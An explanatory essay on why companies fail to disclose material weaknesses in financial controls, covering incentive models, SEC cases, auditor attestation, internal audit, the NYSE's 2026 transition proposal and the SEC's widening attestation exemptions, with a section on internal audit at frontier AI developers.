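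### Weaknesses that managers rate too low

To rate a fault, managers have to judge how likely it is to cause an error that may never have happened. A material error counts as reasonably possible if its chance is more than remote, even if it is well short of likely. Two honest people can easily disagree about whether a fault meets that test.

Managers can also underestimate a weakness by looking only at the error it caused. Suppose a company pays one $3,000 invoice twice because nobody compares new invoices with earlier payments. The $3,000 is trivial, but the comparison should have covered $4 million of payments a year, and the next duplicate could be much larger. In *Remarks before the 2015 AICPA National Conference* (2015), SEC staff reminded managers and auditors to work out which transactions a control is supposed to cover before assessing how serious its failure is.

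At Magnum Hunter, several people noticed the staffing problem, but none of them called it a material weakness. The consultant wrote that the "potential for error in such a compressed work environment" was a substantial risk, but concluded that the problem was not a material weakness. The partner in charge of the outside audit wrote that it "increases the possibility of a material error occurring and being undetected", which is close to the legal definition of a material weakness. He nevertheless reached the same conclusion as the consultant and did not adequately document why. The company's finance chief and chief accounting officer also knew that the department was under strain, and FMG Law says they applied the wrong standard when they rated the problem. All of them settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings. The case shows how a known problem can go undisclosed to investors,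 but not how often this happens.

Some kinds of fault may be especially likely to get a mild rating. *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018) found in an experiment that internal auditors were less likely to call a fault in the "tone at the top" a material weakness than a fault in a specific process. Perhaps a bad example set by senior managers is hard to connect to any one figure in the accounts. Employees may also find it awkward to report their boss's conduct as a material weakness. This is worrying because a bad tone at the top makes it easier for senior managers to override other controls.

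### What disclosure costs a company and its managers

A manager who finds a material weakness and rates it correctly may still have reasons to leave it out of the report. One is to protect the share price, particularly if the manager owns shares or the company is about to sell some. Rice and Weber found that, among companies that restated their accounts, those that needed outside capital were less likely to have reported their weaknesses. Belina reports that Hermanson and Ye found a similar pattern in quarterly reports, where companies that later raised equity were less likely to have given investors an early warning.

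These companies may have had good reason to worry. Shi and Wang (2012), in *Dynamic internal control performance over financial reporting and external financing*, found that companies relied more on debt and less on equity after reporting weaknesses. The shift was larger at companies that had seemed unlikely to have a weakness, as one would expect if the news had surprised investors.

Managers may also leave out weaknesses because they worry about how lenders will react. QSGI, a Florida computer equipment company, had poor control over the inventory at its Minnesota operations in 2008. Sales and warehouse staff often removed items without recording it, and accounting staff often failed to process the paperwork they did receive. The SEC (2014) alleged that the chief executive and the finance chief hid these faults from the auditors. It also alleged that they recorded some inventory and customer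 debts up to a week early so that the company could borrow as much as possible from its main creditor. A truthful report on the controls would have given that creditor a reason to check the figures. This is one extreme case, and there is less evidence that managers leave out weaknesses for fear of lenders than that they do so to raise equity.

Finance chiefs' pay and jobs can depend on the state of their company's controls. *Increased Disclosure Requirements and Corporate Governance Decisions* (Wang, 2010) compared finance chiefs with other senior executives before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Finance chiefs' pay rose at companies with strong controls and fell at companies with weak ones, and forced departures increased only at companies with weak controls. Wang's explanation is that the new disclosures helped boards tell good finance chiefs from bad ones. That is a benefit of disclosure,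 but it also gives finance chiefs with weak controls a reason to make those controls look strong.

Belina also found that companies disclosing material weaknesses were more likely to lose their finance chief than companies with clean reports. Turnover was equally likely whether or not the company had given an early warning in a quarterly report.

Disclosing a weakness does more harm to some managers and companies than to others. A new finance chief can blame a predecessor, and Rice and Weber found that restating companies that had recently changed management were more likely to have reported their weaknesses. New managers may also notice more weaknesses. Companies in poor financial health were also more likely to report, perhaps because their investors already expected bad news. For the same reason, a company that repeats last year's adverse report probably loses much less than one reporting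 a weakness for the first time.

### When a manager gains by reporting

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analyzed a general version of this decision. In their model, someone who has done harm can report it and pay a certain sanction, or stay silent and risk a larger one. People who care only about the expected cost will report if the certain sanction is no larger than the chance of getting caught multiplied by the sanction for getting caught. Applied to a known material weakness, the rule is that a manager who weighs only costs will report it when:

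chance of exposure × penalty if exposed > cost of disclosure

Many managers would report a weakness because the law requires it or because they are honest. The inequality applies to managers who would not report one for those reasons alone.

Suppose the pump manufacturer's finance chief discovers the gap in her list herself and knows it is material. She expects disclosure to cost her $60,000, mostly in lost bonus. If she says nothing and is found out, she expects to lose her job and $300,000. Without an auditor testing the controls, she puts the chance of exposure at 10 percent. The expected cost of silence is $30,000, half the cost of disclosure, so she stays silent. She would report only if she put the chance of exposure above 20 percent. A cautious person might report at a lower chance to avoid the risk of a very large loss.

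Now suppose an auditor will test the controls and has a 50 percent chance of finding the gap. The penalty might be smaller than before, because the auditor would tell the audit committee before the company published anything. The table leaves out the chance that someone discovers the gap later.

| Situation | Chance of exposure | What she loses if exposed | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
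|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor tests the controls | 10% | $300,000 | $30,000 | Silence |
| The auditor may find the gap, and the committee would conclude that she hid it | 50% | $150,000 | $75,000 | Report |
| The auditor may find the gap, but the committee would think she had missed it | 50% | $60,000 | $30,000 | Silence |

In the last row, she loses only what she would have lost by disclosing the gap, so she may as well wait and see whether the auditor finds it. An auditor's tests therefore give her a reason to disclose the gap only if she also expects to suffer for hiding it. But if the auditor does find it, investors will read about it whether or not she wants them to.

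### Penalties for silence and for candor

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority can get people to report their own violations by setting the sanction for those who report at or slightly below the expected sanction for those who do not. The SEC has much less control over the consequences of disclosing a weakness, since investors and boards impose most of them. It can still try to punish nondisclosure more heavily than disclosure.

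Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found instead that penalties were more likely for the 134 restating companies that had reported weaknesses beforehand than for the 525 that had not. The comparison controlled for the size and length of the misstatement and for how the share price reacted to the restatement. The figures in the table come from the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*.

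| Consequence of the restatement | Increase in likelihood if the company had reported weaknesses beforehand |
|---|---|
| Class action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| Replacement of the chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15 to 26% |
| Change of auditor | 6 to 9% |
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |

Rice and colleagues describe the evidence on SEC sanctions as weaker than the rest. UConn School of Business' *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015) explains that an earlier admission matters in lawsuits because investors who sue over false accounts have to prove intent.

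This finding gives the finance chief even less reason to disclose than the simple inequality suggests. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a material error will come to light later, whether or not she discloses the weakness, and that a restatement would cost her $300,000 in either case. Silence then has an expected cost of $30,000, while disclosure costs $60,000 plus the same $30,000. Doubling the penalty for a restatement would add $30,000 to both sides and leave her choice unchanged. Only an extra penalty for having kept quiet would make her report, and at a 10 percent chance of exposure it would have to exceed $600,000. Rice and colleagues found no sign of such a penalty.

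The comparison is imperfect because companies that had reported weaknesses may have had worse ones, in ways the statistical controls did not capture. Of the 525 companies that had not reported any, 211 never acknowledged a weakness, and some of those may not have had one. Managers at other companies may have honestly missed a weakness, and it is reasonable to treat them more gently than managers who knew. But Rice and colleagues found the same pattern among companies with signs of intentional misstatement, where honest ignorance is less likely. Their sample also leaves out companies that hid a weakness and never had to restate, which presumably escaped any penalty.

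The SEC has also penalized companies that did disclose weaknesses. In January 2019 it settled with four companies that had failed to maintain adequate controls over long periods, although most of the weaknesses had been public (Troutman, 2019). There is a good case for such penalties, because without them a company could disclose the same weakness every year and never fix it. But a manager deciding whether to disclose a weakness for the first time might realize that the company could then be penalized for not fixing it soon enough.

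Some evidence suggests that managers of exempt companies do face consequences for misstated accounts. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore compared companies just above and just below the exemption threshold and found that, after a restatement, the exempt ones were more likely to replace their chief executive. They found no such difference for finance chiefs, who are more directly responsible for the accounts, and concluded that replacing the chief executive was largely symbolic. The risk of dismissal may make a chief executive more careful about the accounts, but because the penalty is for restating, it does little to make disclosing a known weakness the more attractive choice.

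### What an auditor changes

Even before testing begins, an auditor can affect whether management reports a weakness to investors. A finance chief who knows that an auditor will examine the journal entries in February has a reason to examine them herself in October and fix any problems by December. She must also be ready to defend her ratings to the auditor, who will publish a separate conclusion. To leave out a known weakness, she would have to hide it from the auditor as well as from investors.

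When testing controls, the auditor may then find remaining faults that managers overlooked or rated too mildly, as auditors often did in Bedard and Graham's study. The auditor must also publish any material weakness that management leaves out. If an auditor raised each of the invented rates by 10 percentage points, the disclosure rate would rise from 39 to 58 percent.

| What happens to 100 material weaknesses | Without an auditor's tests | With an auditor's tests |
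|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds them | 30 | 20 |
| Someone finds them but rates them below material | 21 | 16 |
| The company rates them as material but investors do not learn of them | 10 | 6 |
| Investors learn of them | 39 | 58 |

The real improvement is probably smaller, since Ge and colleagues' estimates implied a gain of about 5 to 11 points. Auditors can fail at the same steps as managers. For example, the audit partner at Magnum Hunter saw the fault but rated it too mildly. Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, in *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*, suggest that auditors fail to detect the relevant controls partly because they lack expertise in this kind of audit and partly because of their incentives. The researchers recommend giving the work to more experienced people with better incentives.

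It is also unclear how much the prospect of an audit affects managers. If it keeps them careful, their controls should get worse once the audits stop. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, found no such decline after the SEC's 2020 exemption, though it could still appear later. For now, the argument that audits deter concealment is based more on reasoning about incentives than on data.

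### Liability, ordinary audits and honest mistakes

One objection is that executives already have a strong reason to be truthful, because they personally certify the company's reports. The QSGI case shows that this liability is real. The SEC found that the finance chief had falsely certified that he had told the auditors about all significant deficiencies. Without admitting or denying the findings, he settled for a $23,000 fine and a five-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. For someone mid-career, the ban could easily cost more than ten times the fine.

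A severe penalty deters less if it is unlikely or slow. The SEC announced the QSGI charges five years after the company filed for bankruptcy. At Magnum Hunter, where the SEC alleged a faulty evaluation and not a cover-up, the finance chief paid $25,000. David Weber, one of the researchers who looked for penalties, said they began their study partly because they had not heard of any large fines for failing to report weaknesses. Personal liability also applies most clearly to weaknesses an executive knows about, which gives nervous executives a reason not to look too closely.

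Another objection is that exempt companies still have auditors, who notice some control faults while checking the accounts. If an auditor finds a material weakness, it must write a private letter about it, which makes it much harder for managers to claim later that they never knew of the weakness or thought it was minor. Kinney and Shepardson thought a management report and an ordinary audit together might be enough for small companies.

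*Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* reaches a similar conclusion for companies with market values below $150 million. After exempt companies had to start publishing management reports, their material misstatements became less likely, and they improved more than small audited companies did over the same period. This is good evidence that self-assessment has some benefit, but weaker evidence that an audit would add nothing, because the audited companies had started reporting on their controls several years earlier and may already have made the easiest improvements.

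Ordinary auditors also depend on what managers tell them. The SEC said QSGI's auditors would have changed their procedures if they had known about the inventory problems. An auditor testing QSGI's controls could also have been misled, but would have had to look for evidence that the inventory procedures worked.

The strongest objection, I think, is that most omissions may be honest mistakes, and penalties are the wrong remedy for those. In the invented example, managers left out 51 of the 61 missing weaknesses because they did not find them or rated them too mildly. Some of those ratings may be self-serving, but heavier fines would do little to prevent honest mistakes and could make managers more reluctant to look for weaknesses. Rice and colleagues want stricter enforcement but concede that it would be difficult because reporting on controls involves so much judgment.

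An attestation helps with honest mistakes as well as concealment, but it is an expensive way to correct honest mistakes. The SEC estimated in 2019 that attestation cost the companies it was proposing to exempt about $210,000 each per year in fees and other expenses. At a company with one overworked accountant, spending that money on a second accountant might prevent more errors.

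## What internal audit adds

A company that finds an attestation too expensive can also pay for internal audit, a team of employees or contractors who test other departments' work and report what they find to the board's audit committee. The team works all year and can examine any area that poses a risk to the company, from payment approvals to factory safety. Investors don't usually see its reports.

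### Between managers and the outside auditor

The usual case for internal audit starts with the directors' dependence on executives for information. Most directors work part-time, and the executives may tell them what they think the directors want to hear. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes internal audit as the remedy for this imbalance. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the company's risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the risk officer's methods.

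Internal auditors are not supposed to run any of the controls they test. In practice, their work can be hard to separate from management's, because managers often use internal auditors' tests as evidence for the management report under Section 404(a). Managers still write the conclusion and may rate a deficiency as less severe than the internal auditor did, but the audit committee will have heard both opinions.

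| | Management's assessment | Internal audit | Auditor attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the testing | Managers, their staff or consultants | Employees or contractors from outside the department under test | The accounting firm that audits the accounts |
| What they test | Controls over financial reporting | Any important risk or control | Controls over financial reporting |
| Who receives the conclusion | Investors | The audit committee and management | Investors |
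| Who can dismiss the testers | Management | Management, the board or both | The audit committee, at a listed company |

The bookkeeper whom the hypothetical pump manufacturer hired for two days did a small part of an internal auditor's job. But the company's managers set the task, so the bookkeeper never asked whether the list of journal entries was complete. An internal auditor free to choose what to examine might have asked in October, when the company could still have fixed the list before year-end.

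### What its independence rests on

If the head of internal audit reports to the finance chief, who sets her bonus and can fire her, any serious finding about the accounts is a criticism of her boss. *The effects of internal audit role and reporting relationships on investor perceptions*, a University of Alabama dissertation, contrasts this arrangement with one in which internal auditors report to the audit committee on strategy and to the chief executive on administration. The second arrangement gives the finance chief less power over them, though the chief executive still has some.

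A reporting line to the board does little good if executives control internal audit's budget. Without disbanding a troublesome team, they can refuse to fund the specialist it needs to test a new computer system, so it matters whether the board approves the budget. The power to dismiss the team's head matters even more. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's main association, wants the board to authorize both the appointment and the removal of that person.

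Even with all this in place, internal auditors are less independent than an outside firm. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and recommends outside checks to complement their work. An internal auditor's whole salary comes from one company, and her next promotion may be into a department she has just tested. The outside auditor also depends on the client's fees, but it has other clients, and PCAOB inspectors may read its files.

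Hiring contractors weakens some of these ties, although a contractor may also hope to have its contract renewed. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) lets a company outsource internal audit to any provider except its own outside auditor, which could otherwise be relying on its own work.

The larger difference is that an outside auditor who finds a material weakness at year-end must publish an adverse opinion, while an internal auditor reports it to the audit committee. Investors then learn of it only if the company discloses it. At an exempt company, internal audit can therefore make it much harder for managers to hide a weakness from the directors, but it cannot stop managers and directors from together hiding one from investors.

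### When outside auditors rely on internal audit

Outside auditors can save time by using internal auditors' tests. AS 2201 allows this in an audit of controls, and another PCAOB standard, AS 2605, explains how to judge an internal audit team. The outside auditor considers the team's objectivity and its competence, including its training and the quality of its records. Signs of objectivity include direct access to the audit committee, board oversight of hiring and firing the team's head, and a rule against team members auditing departments where they recently worked.

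The outside auditor must also check the internal auditors' work, for instance by repeating some of their tests. It cannot share responsibility for its opinion with them.

How much the outside auditor can rely on internal auditors' work depends on the control. At the pump manufacturer, an internal auditor's tests of routine supplier bills might replace most of the outside auditor's own. The outside auditor would have to do much more itself on the estimated cost of warranty repairs, which depends on judgment, on manual journal entries, and on transactions with the managers' relatives or the managers' other businesses. Employees are most likely to face pressure from above in these areas.

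Relying on internal audit carries a risk even where the rules allow it. If the outside auditor accepts a sample that internal auditors drew badly, both may miss the same fault because they are relying on a single test of the control.

### Fewer weaknesses, or more disclosure of them

The number of material weaknesses a company reports is an unreliable measure of the value of internal audit because, as with attestation, a good team should both lower and raise the number. If the team finds a fault in spring, the company can fix it by December and has less to report. A fault found in November may still be open at year-end, and managers will find it harder to leave out of their report once the audit committee knows about it.

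If internal audit reduces the share of companies with a weakness by a fraction *p* and raises the disclosure rate by a fraction *d*, then:

new reported rate = old reported rate × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *d*)

The two effects cancel when *d* = *p* / (1 − *p*). For example, a one-quarter cut in weaknesses cancels a one-third rise in the disclosure rate. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies have a weakness and 60 percent of those disclose it. Twelve companies report a weakness and eight hide or overlook one. With better internal audit, 15 have a weakness and 80 percent of those disclose it. Twelve still report one, so a researcher who counted reports would see no benefit, even though the number of companies that hide or overlook a weakness has fallen from eight to three.

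In *The role of the internal audit function*, Lin, Pizzini and colleagues (2011) studied internal auditing at 214 companies. Companies were less likely to disclose material weaknesses where the internal auditors had more education, built quality checks into their fieldwork, audited financial reporting and followed up on faults found earlier. They were more likely to disclose them where internal auditors graded the results of their audits and coordinated with the outside auditor. Lin and colleagues interpret the first set of results as prevention and the second as better detection and disclosure.

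That reading seems sensible, since following up on an old fault helps a company make sure it is fixed, and talking to the outside auditor informs someone who may have to publish the finding. But these are correlations. A company that can afford well-educated internal auditors can probably afford good accountants too. And a company that already has a material weakness has more to discuss with its outside auditor, so the weakness may explain the coordination.

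Schuett cites the study as evidence that internal audit strengthens controls, which fits only half of its results. He also cites Coram, Ferguson and Moroney (2008) for improved fraud prevention, but they surveyed Australian and New Zealand organizations and found that those with internal audit were more likely to detect and report frauds against themselves. Organizations that outsourced the whole function were less likely to do so than those that kept at least part of it in-house. More reported fraud can be a sign that internal audit is working well, as can more reported weaknesses.

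So the evidence favors internal audit without giving a size for its effect.

### The New York Stock Exchange's 2026 proposal

The NYSE has required listed companies to have internal audit since the reforms that followed Enron's collapse. In August 2013, the SEC approved a grace period that gives newly public companies one year to set it up, according to Davis Polk's *NYSE IPO Companies Gain a Transition Period to Meet Internal Audit Requirements* (2013). On July 31, 2026, the NYSE asked the SEC to extend this period to five years.

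Dunshee (2026), in *IPOs*, quotes the NYSE's reasons. New companies are still upgrading their accounting systems and hiring staff, and their directors need time to learn the business before they can design a useful internal audit team. The NYSE thinks a team built more slowly will be more effective. It also argues that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protects investors, and that its rival Nasdaq does not require internal audit.

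The point about timing has some merit, because an internal auditor who arrives while the company is replacing its accounting software may spend months testing controls that will soon disappear. But this is a better argument for a somewhat longer period than for five years. Even John Heagy, a senior manager at the accounting firm Cherry Bekaert and one of the proposal's few supporters, wrote that five years "may be excessive" but that one year is fast, according to CFO Brew's *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline*.

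The appeal to Sarbanes-Oxley is less convincing because the law's protections are weakest for the same companies. Newly public companies generally publish no management report in their first annual filing, and many need no attestation for about five years. The SEC has also proposed widening the exemptions. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, objected that the NYSE had not properly considered those plans.

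Some opponents, by contrast, overstated the loss of oversight. A form letter in the SEC's files, *Letter Type A*, warns of five years with "absolutely no independent oversight" of internal controls. New companies would still have independent directors on the audit committee and an outside auditor of the accounts, who must tell that committee in writing about any material weakness it notices. But for most of that time, they could have no one independent of management whose job is to look for such weaknesses.

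The IIA's main complaint was the lack of evidence. In the IIA's *Request for Extension of the Comment Period* (2026), its president, Anthony Pugliese, pointed out that the NYSE had not said how many companies the change would affect, what the one-year rule costs them or what a longer wait would mean for investors. The exchange relied on concerns from companies it did not name. The IIA has an interest here because it trains and certifies internal auditors, and many of the others who wrote to the SEC have an interest too. CFO Brew reviewed more than 100 comment letters and found that the vast majority were critical. The objection about missing data is still correct. New Nasdaq companies without internal audit would have been an obvious group to compare with new NYSE companies, although comparing only reported weaknesses would run into the problem of the two opposite effects.

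The proposal was still pending on September 9, 2026, when Cohn reported that the IIA wanted the SEC to reject it (*IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*, 2026). The SEC had 45 days to act from the proposal's publication on August 18, and could extend that to 90 days (Goodwin, *NYSE Seeks to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years*, 2026). The 90 days ended on November 16, but the SEC may also open formal proceedings, which could delay a ruling into 2027. No decision is known.

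### Internal audit at AI developers

In 2023, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI developers) set up internal audit. Several of these companies have published safety frameworks describing how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. The frameworks Schuett discusses include commitments to pause development or deployment if safety measures are too weak for what a model can do.

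A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people who decide whether the measures are good enough have a strong reason to decide that they are. The finance chief who must rate a weakness in her own review is in a similar position. Schuett suggests that internal auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its framework in substance or only formally. They could also check the tests for dangerous capabilities, which the model's developers often run themselves. The developers might leave out an important test, or play down a worrying result because they want to release the model.

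Internal auditors would have an advantage over outsiders because an engineer worried about a model could tell them without sending sensitive technical details outside the company. The auditors could then take the matter to the board.

Schuett also warns that internal audit could delay releases, that executives could undermine its independence, and that few people know both auditing and AI. There are no established methods for the work. An internal auditor who tests payment approvals can rely on decades of practice and a legal definition of a material weakness, but one who tests a safety framework would have to work out much of what counts as a serious fault. Schuett does not think internal audit would be enough and also recommends outside audits and eventual regulation.

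In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine some of the practical choices in setting one up. Auditing the models themselves gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it needs scarce experts and the results go out of date quickly. Auditing who may approve a release or override a safety decision is cheaper, and the findings stay current for longer. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, with an internal head who brings in outside specialists and controls how much secret information each one sees.

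In a later revision of the article, forthcoming in *Risk Analysis*, Schuett says that no frontier developer seemed to have internal audit, though he relied on public information and allowed that a developer might have it under another name. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues were still discussing how developers could introduce it, and saw little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about compliance with safety frameworks. A developer that belongs to a large listed company may well have internal auditors in its parent's finance department, but they may not test the safety framework. The internal monitoring teams promised in the White House accord would fit Schuett's description only if they answered to the board and not to the executives whose work they monitor.

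## Which companies were exempted, and why

More than half of US public companies do not need auditor attestation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made no exception for small or newly listed companies, but Congress and the SEC later added exceptions for different reasons. In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much wider exception, which would leave about four in five companies exempt.

### From a delay to a permanent exemption

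Companies with a public float of $75 million or more have needed an attestation since 2004. For smaller companies, the SEC postponed the requirement several times, until July 2010. The first attestations at larger companies had been expensive, and the SEC and the PCAOB did not finish rewriting their instructions until 2007. A delay could therefore spare small companies the most expensive version of the audit.

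In July 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies with floats below $75 million from attestation, which until then had only been delayed for them. The exemption was part of the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the 2008 financial crisis. GAO attributes this exemption and the next one to concerns about the cost of compliance, whether managers were ready for it, and how it affected the number of listed companies. By then many small companies had published two or three management reports, but no rule had yet required an outside audit of their controls. Congress therefore had to guess what attestation would find at small companies, although it knew what attestation had cost larger ones.

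The Dodd-Frank exemption covers any company outside the two accelerated filer categories. The SEC defines those categories, so it can exempt more companies by changing the definitions. It did so in 2020 and proposes to do so again.

### New companies and companies with little revenue

The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 exempted a new category of recently listed companies, called emerging growth companies, from auditor attestation. The exemption originally covered companies with annual revenue below $1 billion, a limit that rises with inflation and is now $1.235 billion. A company near that limit can usually afford an attestation, so the argument for exempting it must be that it needs time. Its managers may still be hiring accountants and building systems, and the Act gives them up to five years before an auditor must attest to the company's controls. The drawback is that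 investors have no auditor's opinion on the controls while they are new. In fiscal 2021, more than a quarter of first-time attestations were adverse.

In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with revenue below $100 million and a float below $700 million from auditor attestation. Most of the newly exempt companies were smaller reporting companies, which the SEC already allowed to publish less detailed reports. GAO gives the example of biotechnology firms, which can spend years developing a product before they sell anything. Under the old rule, a drug developer with a float of $300 million and no sales had to pay for an attestation with money it had raised for research.

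The SEC's reasoning makes sense for ability to pay, because a drug developer's float reflects what investors hope it will earn someday. But float also measures how much outside investors stand to lose, which is the same for a drug developer as for a manufacturer with an equal float.

| Exemption | Companies covered | Main reason | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC delays, to 2010 | Float below $75 million | High early costs, and managers who were not ready | Until the next deadline |
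| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Float below $75 million | Cost to small companies | As long as the float stays low |
| JOBS Act, 2012 | Recently listed, with revenue below $1 billion (now $1.235 billion) | Making it easier to go public | Up to about five years |
| SEC rule, 2020 | Revenue below $100 million and float below $700 million | Saving scarce cash | As long as both stay low |

The argument for all of these exemptions is that an attestation costs a small company too much for its size, that this cost discourages companies from listing, and that investors in these companies gain little from the attestation. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the other two.

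### What an attestation costs

GAO's 2025 report estimated the cost of attestation from audit fees for 2019 to 2023, because auditors generally do not bill for it separately. In a random sample of 96 companies, fees were 19 percent higher at companies that needed an attestation than at exempt ones. In the year a company lost its exemption, its fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent. GAO warns against generalizing from such a small sample.

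Companies lose the exemption because their float or revenue has grown, and larger companies cost more to audit anyway, so some of the $219,000 increase may have nothing to do with the attestation. But GAO found that fees generally leveled off the following year. If growth were the main cause, fees would probably have kept rising, so most of the increase could well be the cost of the attestation.

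A 13 percent increase is far smaller than the one Kinney and Shepardson found in the early years, when a first control audit more than doubled small companies' audit fees. GAO reported in 2013 that attestation costs had fallen since 2004 for companies of all sizes. The two fee increases may also describe different kinds of companies. If $219,000 was 13 percent of a company's previous fee, that fee was about $1.7 million, far more than a company like the hypothetical pump manufacturer would pay.

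Audit fees don't include the cost of the company's own staff time. In a 2013 survey study that GAO analyzed, auditors' fees made up almost half of total Section 404 spending by companies subject to attestation. Much of the rest pays for management's assessment, which exempt companies still have to carry out.

Two studies GAO reviewed found that Section 404 compliance cost smaller companies more as a percentage of their assets. One reason is that some of the work is about the same at any company. An auditor has to understand how the ledger becomes published accounts whether the company sells $20 million of goods or $2 billion. A simple formula shows the effect:

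cost as a share of float = fixed cost / float + variable rate

Suppose an attestation each year costs a company $150,000 plus 0.02 percent of its float. These numbers are invented, but for a company with a float of $300 million they total $210,000, about what the SEC estimated in 2019 for the companies it was proposing to exempt.

| Public float | Yearly cost of attestation | Cost as a share of float |
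|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $154,000 | 0.77% |
| $75 million | $165,000 | 0.22% |
| $300 million | $210,000 | 0.07% |
| $2 billion | $550,000 | 0.03% |
| $20 billion | $4.15 million | 0.02% |

The largest company pays the most in dollars, but the smallest pays almost 40 times as large a share of its value. The fixed cost hardly matters for companies with a float above about $2 billion.

GAO also attributes the difference to large companies being able to afford better control systems, which reduce their auditors' work, while a small company's auditor may need to test more. This makes an attestation relatively expensive for small companies, but it also suggests that auditors do the extra work where controls are weaker and there are more problems to find.

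### Whether the cost keeps companies from listing

Attestation is expensive enough for small companies that it could affect their decisions. Some managers seem to hold down their company's float to stay below the $75 million threshold, and such managers might also postpone a stock market listing. But if they fear the auditor's findings more than the fee, their reluctance is a poor reason for an exemption.

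George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, reviewed the research on listings in a letter to the SEC about its 2026 proposal. He calls the evidence that lower compliance costs lead more companies to go public and stay public "mixed at best" (Georgiev, 2026). He cites several studies that attribute the decline in small companies' initial public offerings (IPOs) mainly to other causes, including the preferences of large investors and economies of scope, which are savings from combining different activities in one business. For example, a small maker of medical devices may be worth more to a large company that already sells to hospitals than on its own, so its founders sell it instead of listing it.

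The number of companies listed in the United States peaked in 1996, six years before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act therefore cannot have started the decline in listings, though it may have prolonged it.

Existing exemptions further weaken the case for new ones. Since 2012, most newly listed companies have been able to go without an attestation for up to five years, so the cost is years away for many founders deciding whether to list today. Companies that lose the exemption early are mostly large, so extending it to more new companies would mainly help those whose decision to list is least likely to depend on an audit fee.

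### How much investors gain

An attestation is worth its cost if its benefit to investors, as a percentage of the company's float, exceeds the percentage in the last column of the cost table. On those invented costs, a $75 million threshold would be right if attestation were worth 0.22 percent of a company's float each year. A $2 billion threshold would be right only if it were worth about 0.03 percent. Nobody has measured the benefit precisely enough to choose between these figures.

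Studies differ on whether the benefit of attestation is large. McCallen and her co-authors found no gain in reporting quality near the $75 million threshold, while Ge, Koester and McVay estimated that undisclosed weaknesses cost exempt companies more than the exemption saved in audit fees. Both results could be roughly right if attestation does little at most companies and a lot at a few.

Supporters of exemptions also point out that small companies make up little of the stock market. The companies exempt in 2024 accounted for less than 1 percent of all public float, so even serious errors in their accounts would barely affect a fund that owns shares in every listed company. But such errors could ruin someone who had put most of their savings into one of these companies.

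Most of this evidence concerns small companies or companies with little revenue. Established companies with floats between $700 million and $2 billion have needed an attestation since 2004, so researchers have not been able to observe how they behave once exempt.

### The SEC's proposal of May 2026

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed replacing its main filer categories with two and requiring an attestation only from large accelerated filers. According to Venable's *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform* (2026), a company would join that category only if it had a float of at least $2 billion at its measurement date in each of two successive years and had filed reports for at least 60 consecutive months. The present rules require a float of $700 million at one measurement date and one year of reporting.

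The table applies the proposed test to five hypothetical companies as of the rule's effective date. None is an emerging growth company.

| Company | Attestation now | Attestation under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer with a float of $200 million and revenue of $300 million, listed for ten years | Required | Exempt |
| Software company with a float of $1.5 billion, listed for ten years | Required | Exempt |
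| Retailer with a float of $2.3 billion last year and $1.9 billion this year, listed for ten years | Required | Exempt |
| Chip designer with a float of $40 billion, listed for three years | Required | Exempt until it has reported for 60 months |
| Airline with a float of $3 billion in both years, listed for ten years | Required | Required |

According to Mondaq, the SEC estimates that 80.8 percent of public companies would be non-accelerated filers, compared with 64.6 percent now. The 64.6 percent includes today's accelerated filers, most of which need an attestation, so the share exempt from attestation would rise by more, from about 54 percent to 80.8 percent.

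Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, relays a *Financial Times* report that about 1,700 more companies would become exempt and that accounting firms could lose more than $400 million in fees. The companies' shareholders would save the same amount, which is about $235,000 per company and close to GAO's median increase of $219,000. The accounting firms are trying to protect this income, which is a reason to treat their warnings with some caution.

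The SEC argues that having only two filer categories would make the rules easier to follow, because a company can now belong to more than one. Lower costs might also persuade more companies to go public and stay public. SEC chair Paul Atkins says the aim is to "make IPOs great again". The SEC also expects most of the market to remain under the full rules, since affected companies account for only 6.5 percent of total public float, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026).

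The same proposal would also let exempt companies publish two years of financial statements instead of three, disclose less about executives' pay and file their annual reports 90 days after year-end, compared with 60 for large accelerated filers. Two weeks earlier, the SEC had proposed letting all companies report every six months instead of every quarter. If the SEC adopts all these changes at about the same time, researchers will find it hard to tell which of them caused any later change in the number of listings or restatements.

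### Objections to the proposal

Georgiev supports simpler categories but thinks the SEC should not adopt the proposal as written. He counts about 1,600 companies that would no longer have to provide an attestation, 58 percent of those that now do. He counts slightly more, 1,721, that would leave the accelerated categories, probably because some of them are already exempt as emerging growth companies.

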